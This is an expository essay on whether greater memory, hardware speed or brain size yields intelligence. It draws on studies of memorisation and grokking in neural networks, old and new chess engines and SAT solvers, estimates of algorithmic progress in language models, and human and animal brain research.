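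To tell these apart, they used a second model, the *reference model*, which had trained on much more text and served as a standard for what anyone with a good general knowledge of the language could predict. The more predictable a model finds a passage, the fewer bits it takes to write the passage down with that model's help. A model has memorised a passage to the extent that it saves bits beyond those the reference model already saves:

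memorised bits = (bits needed with the reference model) − (bits needed with both models)

Suppose a passage takes 200 bits to encode with the reference model's help and 150 with the help of the model under study. The model under study has then memorised 50 bits of the passage. If the passage instead takes 220 bits with the model under study, that model saves nothing beyond what the reference model already saves, so it has memorised none of the passage. Whatever the model can predict from general regularities, such as grammar or arithmetic, counts as generalisation.

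Morris and colleagues then trained models on web text collections of different sizes, split into 64-token passages with duplicates removed. When the collection was small, models memorised it. As it grew towards the limit of what a model could store, the model got worse at predicting unseen text. Once the collection exceeded that limit, at around 100,000 passages, the model rapidly got better at predicting unseen text and memorised less about individual passages. Researchers call this pattern of getting worse and then better *double descent*.

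They theorize that a model with no room left for separate items has to save space by storing what the items have in common only once, which also helps it with new items. Similarly, a child might memorize twenty sums but would do better to learn addition if there were twenty thousand. Random data have nothing in common, so the models in the earlier experiment stopped storing more.

The same experiments show that even reciting a text is weak evidence of having stored it. Morris and colleagues gave models the first 32 tokens of a passage and checked whether they could produce the rest. Models trained on very small datasets could do this for every training passage. Models trained on large ones succeeded only occasionally, and almost exactly as often on passages they had never seen, so those successes must have come from generalisation.

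If networks generalised only because they lacked room to memorise, a network with room to spare would never need to generalise. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, tested this on small networks that learned division in *modular arithmetic*, where numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock. On a seven-hour clock, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 5 × 2 is 10, which is three hours past seven. They trained the networks on half of the possible equations for a given clock and tested them on the other half, a test that a network would fail if it had only memorised.

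With a 113-hour clock, the training half contains 6,328 equations, and memorising the answers takes about 43,000 bits. These networks could store about 0.8 bits per parameter, so a network needed roughly 55,000 parameters to store them all. The smallest networks learned neither the training equations nor the rule. Somewhat larger ones got the unseen equations right as soon as they got the training equations right, and so did networks with well over 55,000 parameters. Only even larger networks memorised first and generalised later, a delay known as *grokking*.

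Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorising and learning the rule. They measured how many passes through the data a network took to memorise random answers containing the same amount of information, and how many it took to learn the division rule. Memorising gets much faster when a network has spare capacity. By their fitted formula, it takes about 3,100 passes if the data would fill half of the network's capacity, but only about 37 if they would fill a tenth. Larger networks also learned the rule in fewer passes, but their memorising sped up more. Grokking began near the network size at which memorising became faster than learning the rule, though typically with about a third fewer parameters than that crossing point predicted.

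This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the "no room" theory, at least for small networks doing clock arithmetic. The statistical comparison covered only ten clock sizes, and nobody has yet made the same measurements for models that learn from ordinary text.

The experiment also shows that extra storage needn't make a system less intelligent. The large networks eventually learned the rule, in fewer passes than the smaller ones. But for part of their training they answered every question they had been trained on correctly and failed on new ones, so a test made up of old questions would have badly overstated their intelligence.

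### A definition of knowing

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) distinguishes memorising from generalising by the length of a system's description. A system *memorises* if its description must grow with the number of its outputs. It *knows* a domain if its description stays the same length while the number of correct outputs grows without limit. The description includes the system's program and stored data but not the temporary working memory it uses while running.

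Choi also defines a quantity called *intelligence density*:

I = log₂ N / C

Here C is the length of the description in bits, and N is the number of independent outputs. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help to describe the other. A random-number program therefore doesn't score highly just for producing a long stream of numbers, because each number determines the next.

A multiplication table for single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each. A table for numbers below 100 has 10,000 entries. The method children learn at school for multiplying larger numbers needs only the single-digit table and, by Choi's estimate, about 100 bits of rules for carrying and splitting numbers into digits.

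| System | Description (C) | Products it covers (N) | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table for single digits | 700 bits | 100 | 0.01 |
| Table for numbers below 100 | 70,000 bits | 10,000 | 0.0002 |
| School method, numbers of n digits | 800 bits | 10²ⁿ | 0.008 × n |

(Choi allows 7 bits for every entry, which is too few for four-digit products. Correcting this would double the larger table.)

The larger table takes up almost ninety times the storage of the school method and can do much less. A table of the products of ten-digit numbers would take up over 800 million terabytes, whereas the method still fits into 100 bytes. Choi applies the same measure to Block's machine. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible conversations of a hundred words, and a table with a reply to each would have an intelligence density of about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰.

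The phrase "without limit" raises a difficulty, because no person or computer has the time and paper to multiply arbitrarily long numbers. Block had made the same point against critics who wanted a conversation test of unlimited length, noting that nobody would live long enough to pass a test that lasted five hundred years. The claim that a person *would* keep going if given more time and paper is about the person's inner workings, and a test of behaviour alone can't establish it. Choi's definition can accept such a claim because it already refers to inner workings through C. In practice, Choi suggests testing a system on cases too large for it to have stored.

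The definition also has some odd consequences. An electronic circuit that adds two numbers of a fixed width "computes" but doesn't "know" addition, because wider numbers would need a larger circuit. A short program that adds numbers of any length does "know" it, even if both give the same answers to every sum that fits the circuit.

Reading I as a measure of general intelligence raises a more serious problem. A 100-byte multiplication program has a far higher density at multiplication than a human brain. Choi attributes the brain's low density in any one domain to its covering so many. That is reasonable, but it means the definition is much better at separating knowing from memorising than at ranking the systems that know, which for Choi include both human brains and large language models.

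### What storage is good for

In the school method, 700 of the 800 bits are a memorised multiplication table. Choi describes a man who has never learned it and can only add single digits, carry and write on a scratchpad. He works out 3 × 4 by adding 3 four times, and can multiply larger numbers the same way if he is patient. Learning the table wouldn't let him find any product he couldn't find already, but it would save him a lot of additions. If capability means what someone can do in a limited time, the memorised table makes him more capable.

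He also needs the scratchpad because, although he can easily remember the rules, he can't keep the partial sums in his head. Someone who multiplies reliably with a pencil will often fail without one, even when following the same rules. Reasoning therefore depends partly on working memory, which Choi's C leaves out. With more working memory, the same procedure can handle longer problems.

No rule can derive a stranger's telephone number from their name, or the French word for "spoon" from the English one, so a system has to store such facts or know where to look them up. Block notes that a system can be intelligent and know nothing about current events, as a castaway might. But a castaway who had missed twenty-five years of medicine would be a poor doctor. A machine that stores more of these facts can do more tasks, as long as it has a procedure for using them.

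Chess programs show how much storage can add to a system that already has a good procedure. Most of their strength comes from searching through possible moves, but they can also look up positions in *endgame tables*. These list the result with best play for every position with only a few pieces left. Computers build the tables by working backwards from checkmate, so a program that looks up a position uses results that another machine calculated years earlier.

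*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* calls storing endgame tables a classic trade-off between space and computation. It puts the tables for up to seven pieces at 140 terabytes and says they "seem to be worth about 50 ELO". Elo is the chess rating scale, and a player with a 50-point lead can expect to score about 57% against an opponent, rather than 50%. Giving a program more working memory, where it keeps positions it has already examined, appears to add only a few points.

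Fifty points is a real advantage between evenly matched programs, but a small gain for 140 terabytes of data. The tables are perfect for positions with up to seven pieces, and no amount of intelligence could improve on them there. But a game starts with 32 pieces, and one side has often won long before only seven are left. A strong program also plays many of these endings correctly without the tables. The tables can't be extended to the whole game because chess has more than 10⁴⁰ possible positions, so a program still has to work out its moves for most of the game.

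## How much does faster hardware achieve without better algorithms?

How well a chess program plays depends on its algorithm and the speed of its computer, both of which have improved greatly since the 1990s. Researchers can separate their effects by running old programs on new computers and new programs on old ones.

### Old and new programs on logic problems

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, tried this with *satisfiability problems*. Each problem consists of statements that can be true or false and conditions on them. The task is to find a combination of true and false values that meets every condition, or to show none exists. Suppose that Ann or Bob must come to a dinner, Bob will come only if Carol does, and Carol won't come if Ann does. Three guests allow only eight combinations, but every extra guest doubles the number. Engineers use programs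 called *solvers* on much larger problems, for example to check computer chip designs.

The simplest solvers try true or false for one statement after another, work out the consequences, and go back when they reach a contradiction. In the late 1990s, solvers that also learn from contradictions became dominant. They identify which earlier choices caused the contradiction and add a condition that rules out that combination.

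Fichte and colleagues gave each solver 200 problems, with a limit of 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory per problem. The old computer was a 1999 Pentium III running at 467 MHz. The new one, from 2019, ran at up to 3 GHz. All six main solvers learn from contradictions, so the comparison measured two decades of refinements to that technique.

| Solver | Problems solved on the 1999 computer | Problems solved on the 2019 computer |
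|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Average of the old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| Average of the new solvers | 94 | 191 |

On average, the new computer alone added 27 problems and the new solvers alone added 41. Making both changes added 138, about twice the sum of the separate gains, 68. The new solvers on the new computer averaged 191 problems in total, while compounding the two percentage gains would predict about 142.

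So how much the hardware contributed depended on the solver. The old solvers solved 27 more problems on the new computer than on the old one, and the new solvers solved 97 more. Grasp solved only three more, despite twenty years of hardware progress.

The computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote solvers of several generations in a uniform style, so they can be compared more cleanly. His plain backtracking solver solved 6 problems on the old computer and 4 on the new one, while his solver that learns from contradictions solved 31 on the old computer and 98 on the new one. But faster hardware could sometimes make up for the weaker method. When another program simplified the problems first, the backtracking solver solved 45 on the new computer, more than the learning solver did on the old one.

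The contest has biases in both directions. Developers have often used this set of problems to tune their solvers, which favours the newer ones. But Fichte and colleagues chose solvers that do one thing at a time, so the comparison leaves out the new computer's ability to run many calculations in parallel. The result also depends on the scoring method. If a problem counts as solved when any of a team's three solvers can do it, the new solvers on the old computer and the old solvers on the new computer each solve 124 problems.

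Of the new solvers, MapleSat19 performed best on the new computer and worst on the old one. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it to modern hardware. If so, an algorithm can be "better" partly because it suits the computers of its time.

### Old and new chess programs

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2021) proposed two matches between an old chess program and a new one to measure this effect. In the first, the old program plays at its usual strength, and the new program's computation is reduced until the two are even. In the second, the new program plays at its usual strength, and the old program's computation is increased until it catches up. If new programs need less computation at every level of play, the ratio of the two programs' computation should be similar in both matches.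 If programmers have adapted new programs to bigger computers, the ratio should be much larger in the second match.

Hippke (2020) had already done something like the first match in *Measuring hardware overhang*. In 1997, IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, with 30 processors and 480 chips built for chess. Hippke wanted to know how little hardware a modern program would need to play at Kasparov's level. Hippke tested Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, and imitated slower and slower machines by limiting how many positions it could examine.

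Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's rating of 2850 at 68 million instructions per second. A 1994 desktop computer with a 486 processor could run 70 million. So with today's algorithms, a desktop computer could have beaten the world champion three years before a supercomputer did.

Hippke didn't run the program on a real 486 and didn't reduce its memory to what such a machine would have had, so the date is approximate. Where the gap was widest, better algorithms had the same effect as 100 to 1,000 times more computation. The gap narrowed on even older machines, because a very slow computer performs poorly with any algorithm.

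Hippke set a modern Stockfish against Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, on the same modern computer. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, so the match couldn't measure how much weaker Rebel was. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* therefore compares a closer pair, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much computation to match Stockfish 13.

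Over the same eight years, the number of positions a good home computer could examine per second rose about eightfold, from 10 million to 78 million. Eight times the computation raised Stockfish 3's rating by 189 points. This is 50% of the gap according to a rating list that compares many programs, but only 30% according to the Stockfish team's own matches between versions, which exaggerate differences. Counting doublings of computation instead gives 60%, because Stockfish 3 needed five to catch up and the hardware supplied three. All these percentages come from the same games, which lasted 30 seconds or less, so the balance between hardware and algorithms might differ in slow chess.

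The ratio of 32 does not include the computation used to train the neural network that Stockfish has used to judge positions since version 12. Christiano wanted to exclude knowledge produced this way, or at least measure it separately, if producing it took more computation than people could practically have used in the old program's day. Otherwise, an improvement that came partly from large computers would be credited entirely to better algorithms.

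A commenter on Christiano's post estimates that doubling the computation adds about 300 Elo points when a program has very little, about 70 in the range where programs normally run, and only about 30 after about ten doublings. Against a previously equal opponent, a gain of 300 points would raise a player's expected score from 50% to 85%, while a gain of 30 would raise it to 54%. Looking one move further ahead multiplies the number of positions to examine, so each doubling lets a program look only a fraction of a move further.

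### How researchers estimate efficiency in AI

Nobody could train a modern language model on a computer from 1999, so researchers estimate the contribution of algorithms from existing models. They look at how quickly the computation needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation needed to train an image classifier as good as the best of 2012 has fallen by a factor of about three each year.

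*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader estimate. It first combines many tests to put very different models on one scale, because early models fail every question on a hard test and recent ones answer nearly everything on an easy one. The paper uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, and gives each model a capability and each test a difficulty so that together they fit the scores as closely as possible. A model should score 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its capability. GPT-4's capability is 1.60 on this scale, and GPT-5's is 2.65.

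They then assumed that capability depends on training computation like this:

C = k ln F + b

Here C is capability, F is the number of operations used in training, k measures how much extra computation helps, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms. Ho and colleagues found an average k of 0.168 by comparing models of different sizes that a single developer had trained by the same method. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

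Faster hardware alone would account for about an eighth of the recent progress in leading models, by a rough estimate from the same numbers. These models have improved by about 0.55 units a year. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computation in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, which with fixed algorithms would add only 0.23 units, or about two-fifths of the actual progress. Most of that fourfold growth came from spending more money, while chips improved about 1.5-fold a year for the same price. To keep up the full pace with fixed algorithms, developers would have to increase training computation about 26-fold every year.

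These figures are no more reliable than the value of k, which came from three families of four models each. The three families gave estimates of fourfold, fivefold and twentyfold improvement in efficiency a year. Allowing for statistical error, Ho and colleagues give a range from a factor of one (no improvement) to fifty.

Estimates from other methods differ even more. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the figure at between 16 and 60 times per year, based on how little computation later models needed to match an earlier model. According to a comment on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, the result depends mainly on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous amounts of computation to make up for inefficient methods. Such models are easy to catch up with, so the result is weaker evidence of progress among the most efficient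 models.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran an experiment closer to the logic contest. They trained small models with combinations of methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. The 2019 collection contained only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. By 2025, developers were using trained classifiers to pick the most useful text from the whole web. Patel and Han tested the models on ten sets of fairly easy questions. Better text cut the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better models by a factor of 3.7.

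Together, these gains come to about 44-fold in six years, or a little under twofold a year, far below the sixfold estimate. Patel and Han looked only at *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and their largest training runs used just 10¹⁹ operations. They also think that selecting text carefully may matter less for large models, which have room to store a lot of low-value text.

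Their result also complicates the word "algorithm", because a better collection of text is better information rather than a better procedure, although selecting it may take a good procedure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise suggests that data quality may account for most of what people call algorithmic progress. The distinction makes little difference to the inference from hardware to intelligence, since more chips supply neither better data nor better procedures.

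Evidence from inside the companies also suggests that hardware accounts for less than half of the growth in capabilities. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated this growth in recent years (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were among the most capable in the world. Outside estimates had typically been higher. A single H100 chip would take about 3,000 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish concluded that computing power tracks progress less closely than outsiders had expected.

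"Most" allows for exceptions, and a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more. We also can't tell from a total below 10²⁶ what the algorithms contributed unless we know how well older methods would have done with the same computation.

A comparison of two OpenAI models comes closer to isolating a change of method. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 predicted text about equally well after pretraining, but had capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from *reinforcement learning*, a later stage of training in which a model tries tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. This stage also takes computation, so the comparison shows the value of a new way to use hardware, not of a method that needs no extra computation.

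### More time to think

The o3 model also writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, which GPT-4o normally does not. This uses more computation during *inference*, the work a model does after training. Running the same model on the same question several times also uses more computation during inference.

Chess programs offer the clearest measurements, because doubling a program's time per move has much the same effect as doubling the speed of its computer. The falling gains per doubling therefore apply to time as well as speed. Hippke found that the rating of Leela Chess Zero, a program built around a neural network that stays fixed during play, rose by a roughly constant amount with each doubling of computation over the range tested. It gained slightly more from extra computation than conventional programs did, but played worse than they did when computation was scarce.

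A program with a good neural network can outperform one that does far more computation during play. A participant in the discussion of Christiano's proposal gives the example of the Go program KataGo. On a single processor core, with almost no search beyond the network's initial output, KataGo has a strong amateur's rating on an online server. Older Go programs can't reach that level even on large clusters of computers. But training the network took modern hardware, so the participant credits faster computers rather than new ideas with most of the improvement.

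For language models, Ho and colleagues give GPT-4o a score of 1.77 and o3, at its highest thinking setting, a score of 2.51. They fitted a formula that converts these scores into the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. By that formula, o3 can complete tasks about fifteen times as long as GPT-4o can.

Thinking time can't explain all of this difference, because reinforcement learning had also changed the model, and extra reasoning only helps a model that is good at reasoning. Ho and colleagues found that leading models began improving almost twice as fast in 2024, and every model that set a new record after September of that year was a reasoning model. But the best-fitting date for the speed-up was several months before the first reasoning models came out, so they may not fully explain it.

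If repeated attempts at a problem are independent and each has a chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in a hundred attempts. If it succeeds only once in a million attempts, its chance in a hundred attempts is one in ten thousand. If it lacks an idea that the solution requires, it has no chance. In practice, attempts aren't independent, because a model that misunderstands a question once will often misunderstand it again.

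Someone also has to pick out the successful attempt. This is easy in the dinner guest example, because anyone can check a proposed list against the three conditions. It is much harder for a business plan, where the reader may have to judge each of a hundred drafts.

Extra thinking is getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed test score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 each year since 2023. They attribute the decline to better hardware, better algorithms, more efficient ways of serving users and competition between companies.

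### The bitter lesson

The strongest case for hardware comes from Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. In a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton argued that AI researchers had made the same mistake for decades. They built human knowledge of chess, speech or vision into their programs, which helped at first, but general methods that could use more and more computation eventually outperformed these programs. The two main methods were search, as in Deep Blue, and learning, as in neural networks.

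Sutton's essay is mainly about which algorithms to look for, and it doesn't imply that a faster computer would have made the old ones succeed. Search and learning, which it favours, are algorithms too. *Measuring hardware overhang* summarises the essay as saying that growth in computation is worth orders of magnitude, while clever algorithms are worth a factor of two or less. That reading is hard to reconcile with Hippke's own results, in which better algorithms were worth a factor of at least 100.

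The history of chess programs since then fits this point fairly well. Stockfish's developers spent years improving its hand-written rules for judging positions, then adopted a neural network that learned to judge them. Language models fit it too. Patel and Han think that research on model design contributed mainly by making it possible to use more computation. When developers make a model bigger without changing its design, training can become unstable, exceed the chips' memory, or become too slow to finish. Much of the research went into removing these obstacles.

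Many improvements also help large models a great deal but small ones only a little. The best-known example is the *transformer*, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Around 2018 it replaced an older design, the LSTM, which reads text one word at a time. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the change made a huge difference, and the transformer's advantage grows as developers use more computation.

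This makes it hard to say how much of the progress is due to the algorithm. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for *mixture of experts*, the design that lets models such as Kimi K3 use only some of their parameters at a time. In this example, it saves about 10% in a training run of 10²⁰ operations but makes a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. Someone who measures it at the larger size will credit the algorithm with a fourfold gain, although most of that gain would not have appeared if developers had kept their old hardware. Davidson thinks the error is small if companies compare their algorithms every few months, before their hardware has grown much.

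Ho and colleagues had too little data to test for this effect, so their estimate assumes that an algorithm helps equally at every size. Genewein and colleagues make a similar simplification when they multiply better chips, greater spending and better algorithms into a single growth rate of "effective compute", which they put at about tenfold a year. That rate is a convenient summary of past progress but a poor guide to what would happen if one of the factors stopped growing, because the others might then help less, just as the 2019 computer helped the old solvers far less than the new ones.

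Sutton's argument therefore supports a qualified version of premise 2. Over decades, the available computation has limited what AI can do, as long as researchers keep finding methods that can use it. Finding those methods also takes computation, because researchers have to train models to learn which ideas work.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the rate of progress as proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (computation for experiments)^0.45. If these assumed exponents are right, doubling the computation without adding researchers, human or AI, speeds up progress by about 37%. Few people in the field doubt that experiments matter. Kaplan, who gives algorithms most of the credit for recent progress, still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

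## Are people and animals with faster or bigger brains more intelligent?

Researchers can run a chess program on a faster computer and measure how much better it plays, but they can't move a person's mind to a faster brain. Psychologists instead mostly check whether people who already have faster or larger brains score higher on intelligence tests.

People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on all the others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Psychologists call the statistical factor behind this pattern the *general factor*, or *g*, and use IQ scores to estimate it. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) reports that *g* accounts for about 40% of the differences in people's test scores and that nobody knows what causes *g*.

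### Speed

In the simplest test of mental speed, a person presses a button as soon as a light comes on. Harder versions have up to eight lights, each with its own button. *Intelligence and speed of information-processing* (Sheppard and Vernon, 2008) reviewed 172 studies of speed and intelligence with 53,542 participants. The correlation between reaction time and g ranged from −0.22 with one light to −0.40 with eight, so people with shorter reaction times tend to have higher scores. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences in one measure that the other can predict, so reaction time predicts between 5% and 16% of the differences in g.

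Part of this link may come from the tests themselves. According to *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?*, putting a time limit on a reasoning test makes the score depend partly on mental speed. But speed also correlates with scores on untimed reasoning tests, so time limits can't explain the whole link.

More intelligent people are faster at some stages of mental processing but not others, according to *Neurocognitive Psychometrics of Intelligence* (Schubert and Frischkorn, 2020). Electrodes on the scalp pick up a series of waves after a person sees something. The later waves, which reflect evaluating what the person saw and choosing a response, arrive sooner in more intelligent people. The early waves, which reflect sensory processing, do not, although they should if intelligence depended on how fast the brain's wiring carries signals. In one study, the timing of the later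 waves across three tasks explained about 80% of the differences in intelligence, but this figure is remarkably high and comes from that study alone.

Top speed also matters less than one might expect. *A meta-analysis of the worst performance rule*, which covers 19 studies and 3,767 people, found that people's fastest responses correlated with ability at only −0.18, more weakly than their slower responses did. Intelligent people seem to differ from others less in their top speed than in how rarely they are slow, perhaps because their attention lapses less often, and a faster chip would not obviously prevent such lapses.

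Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018), in *Faster, but not smarter*, tested whether speed causes intelligence by speeding people up. They gave 47 participants nicotine through the skin on one occasion and a placebo on another, and neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which was which. In one task, participants memorised a short list and then decided whether a given item had been on it. Nicotine shortened their reaction times and the delay before one of the later brain waves, but had no significant effect on their intelligence test scores. Schubert and colleagues concluded that greater speed doesn't cause greater intelligence, and suggested that some structural feature of the brain produces both.

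That conclusion is stronger than the data justify. *Faster equals smarter?*, a conference abstract on the experiment, reports p = .078 for the intelligence tests. If nicotine had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur about 8% of the time. Researchers usually require less than 5% before they claim an effect, but missing that threshold doesn't show that there is no effect. The estimated effect on the intelligence tests (5% of the variance) was not far below the effect on reaction times (8%).

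Even if speed causes intelligence, the effect of nicotine should be small. Suppose nicotine speeds people up by a third of a standard deviation, and speed has a correlation of 0.3 with intelligence entirely because it causes intelligence. Test scores should then rise by a tenth of a standard deviation, or 1.5 IQ points. An experiment with 47 people could easily miss that.

An earlier study, *Smoking and Raven IQ*, did find that participants scored significantly higher on Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a test of working out which shape completes a pattern, in a session where they smoked than in one where they didn't. But people know whether they have just smoked, so their expectations could have affected the result. If they were regular smokers, going without a cigarette might also have lowered their scores in the other session. *Effects of nicotine on perceptual speed* (Stough, Mangan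 and colleagues, 1995) addressed part of this problem by including a condition in which people only pretended to smoke. Real smoking still made perception faster, but the experiment did not measure reasoning.

Nicotine changes more than speed, so it isn't equivalent to a faster chip either. Science Norway's *Nicotine worsens processing ability* describes a Danish experiment in which people tried to remember letters shown for a fraction of a second. With nicotine in their blood, they started processing the letters sooner and recalled more of them after very short exposures, but their processing was worse overall. The nicotine experiments therefore leave open whether faster processing makes people more intelligent.

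Studies that follow children as they grow up suggest a larger role for speed. Schubert and Frischkorn cite research in which the condition of the brain's *white matter*, the insulated fibres that connect its regions, predicted later gains in processing speed. These gains predicted improvements in working memory and then in reasoning. This order suggests that speed contributes to intelligence, though such studies can't rule out another cause for all of these changes.

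Intelligent people aren't always faster. *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* (Schirner, Deco and Ritter, 2023) analysed 1,176 people's answers to 24 pattern puzzles of increasing difficulty, with no time limit. People with higher intelligence scores reached the correct answer faster on the first eight puzzles but took longer on the other sixteen. Comparing people on the same puzzle matters because high scorers get further through the test, and the harder puzzles they attempt would raise their average times.

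Schirner and colleagues also built computer models of 650 of the participants' brains. In these models, networks with less synchronised regions settled on an answer before processing enough evidence, while more synchronised networks took longer and made fewer mistakes. The researchers argue that people do better on hard puzzles when they hold off deciding until they have solved the smaller problems within each puzzle.

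This is good evidence that answering quickly is different from answering well, but it doesn't show that a slow brain is an advantage. Someone who spends two minutes on a puzzle does more thinking than someone who gives up after thirty seconds, much as a reasoning model does more computation when it writes out a long chain of thought. If the same person's brain ran twice as fast, they would presumably reach the same answer in one minute.

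### Size

*Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 86 studies of brain volume and IQ, with more than 26,000 participants, and found a correlation of 0.24. The estimate could range from 0.10 to 0.37 depending on which studies were included and how they were combined, but most reasonable choices gave a figure in the mid-0.20s. Selective publication probably inflated the correlation somewhat.

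A correlation of 0.24 means that brain size predicts about 6% of the differences in IQ. People whose brains are one standard deviation (roughly a tenth) larger than average would score 3.6 points higher on average. Men have considerably larger brains than women, yet Deary and colleagues report that the sexes differ very little or not at all in average intelligence. They think other features of the brain's structure and connections probably compensate for the difference in size.

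The case that brain size affects intelligence is stronger than the case that brain speed does. Lee and Morris (2025) report that even within a family, the sibling with the larger brain tends to have the higher IQ, with a correlation of about 0.18. Because siblings share a home and parents, this correlation can't come from differences between families, such as richer families having children with both larger brains and higher scores.

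Lee and Morris also describe a genetic test. If a larger brain raises intelligence, every genetic variant that enlarges the brain should also raise intelligence at least slightly. But a variant that raises intelligence need not enlarge the brain, because it could work in some other way, such as by improving how synapses adjust. Researchers found this asymmetry. All 24 of the variants most clearly linked to brain volume affected IQ in the same direction, but only 151 of the 243 variants most clearly linked to IQ (62%) affected brain volume in the same direction.

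The first of these patterns weakened when larger studies added more variants. Lee and Morris suspect that total volume is a proxy for something else, possibly the number of neurons in certain regions. If so, a larger brain raises intelligence only when it has more neurons in those regions.

Evidence from animals with much larger brains than ours supports this suspicion. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted the neurons of an African elephant by grinding its brain into a liquid, stirring it evenly and counting the cell nuclei in small samples. The elephant had three times as many neurons as a person, but 97.5% of them were in the *cerebellum*, a region at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. Its *cerebral cortex*, the folded outer layer that carries out much of perception and reasoning, had only a third as many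 neurons as ours.

| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale (2025 count) | 2.7 kg | 57 billion | 3.2 billion |
| Minke whale (2007 count) | not given | not given | 12.8 billion |
| Long-finned pilot whale (2014 count) | 3.6 kg | not given | 37.2 billion |

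Extending the human trend to the elephant shows how badly it works outside our species. At 3.6 IQ points for every extra tenth of brain mass, a brain three times the size of ours would have an IQ of about 170. Elephants have excellent long-term memories, but *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* notes that they do less well than chimpanzees at using tools and recognising themselves in mirrors. (Both tests arguably favour an animal with hands and good eyesight.)

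Herculano-Houzel and colleagues think the number of neurons in the cortex explains why humans outperform elephants. However, Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) estimated in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* that pilot whales have almost twice as many cortical neurons as people. They concluded that the number of cortical neurons can't be what makes humans cognitively superior, at least to whales.

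The microscope estimates for ten whales came from counting an average of 198 neurons per animal in small samples of tissue and scaling up. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, believe that this method samples too little of a large brain. They dissected the whole right half of a minke whale's brain, divided its cortex into 148 pieces and applied the liquid method to each. Their total was 3.2 billion cortical neurons, a quarter of an earlier microscope estimate for the species. The same group had predicted only about 3 billion for a pilot whale's cortex.

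The newer count covers far more tissue, so it is probably more accurate, though it comes from one animal and from researchers who had long defended the neuron-counting hypothesis. Human counts are uncertain too. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10, 16.5 and 21 billion cortical neurons, and individual people within each study differed by 100% or more. Whichever whale figure is right, neither brain mass nor the total number of neurons ranks species by intelligence.

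### Memory

The Soviet neuropsychologist Alexander Luria spent almost thirty years studying Solomon Shereshevsky, a former newspaper reporter with an extraordinary memory, and described him in *The Mind of a Mnemonist* (1968). Shereshevsky could repeat lists of seventy words or numbers and still remembered some of them fifteen years later. He turned each item into a vivid image, often placing the images along a street he imagined walking down.

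Luria once gave Shereshevsky rows of numbers that began 1 2 3 4, 2 3 4 5 and 3 4 5 6. He memorised them image by image, as usual, without noticing the pattern. He also struggled to follow abstract passages, because each word called up an image that distracted him from the overall meaning. Someone with an ordinary memory would have needed to find the rule, much as a neural network with little spare capacity does. Luria's account concerns only one man, so we can't infer from it whether a better memory usually has these drawbacks. But it shows that a person can have a vast memory without a matching gain in reasoning.

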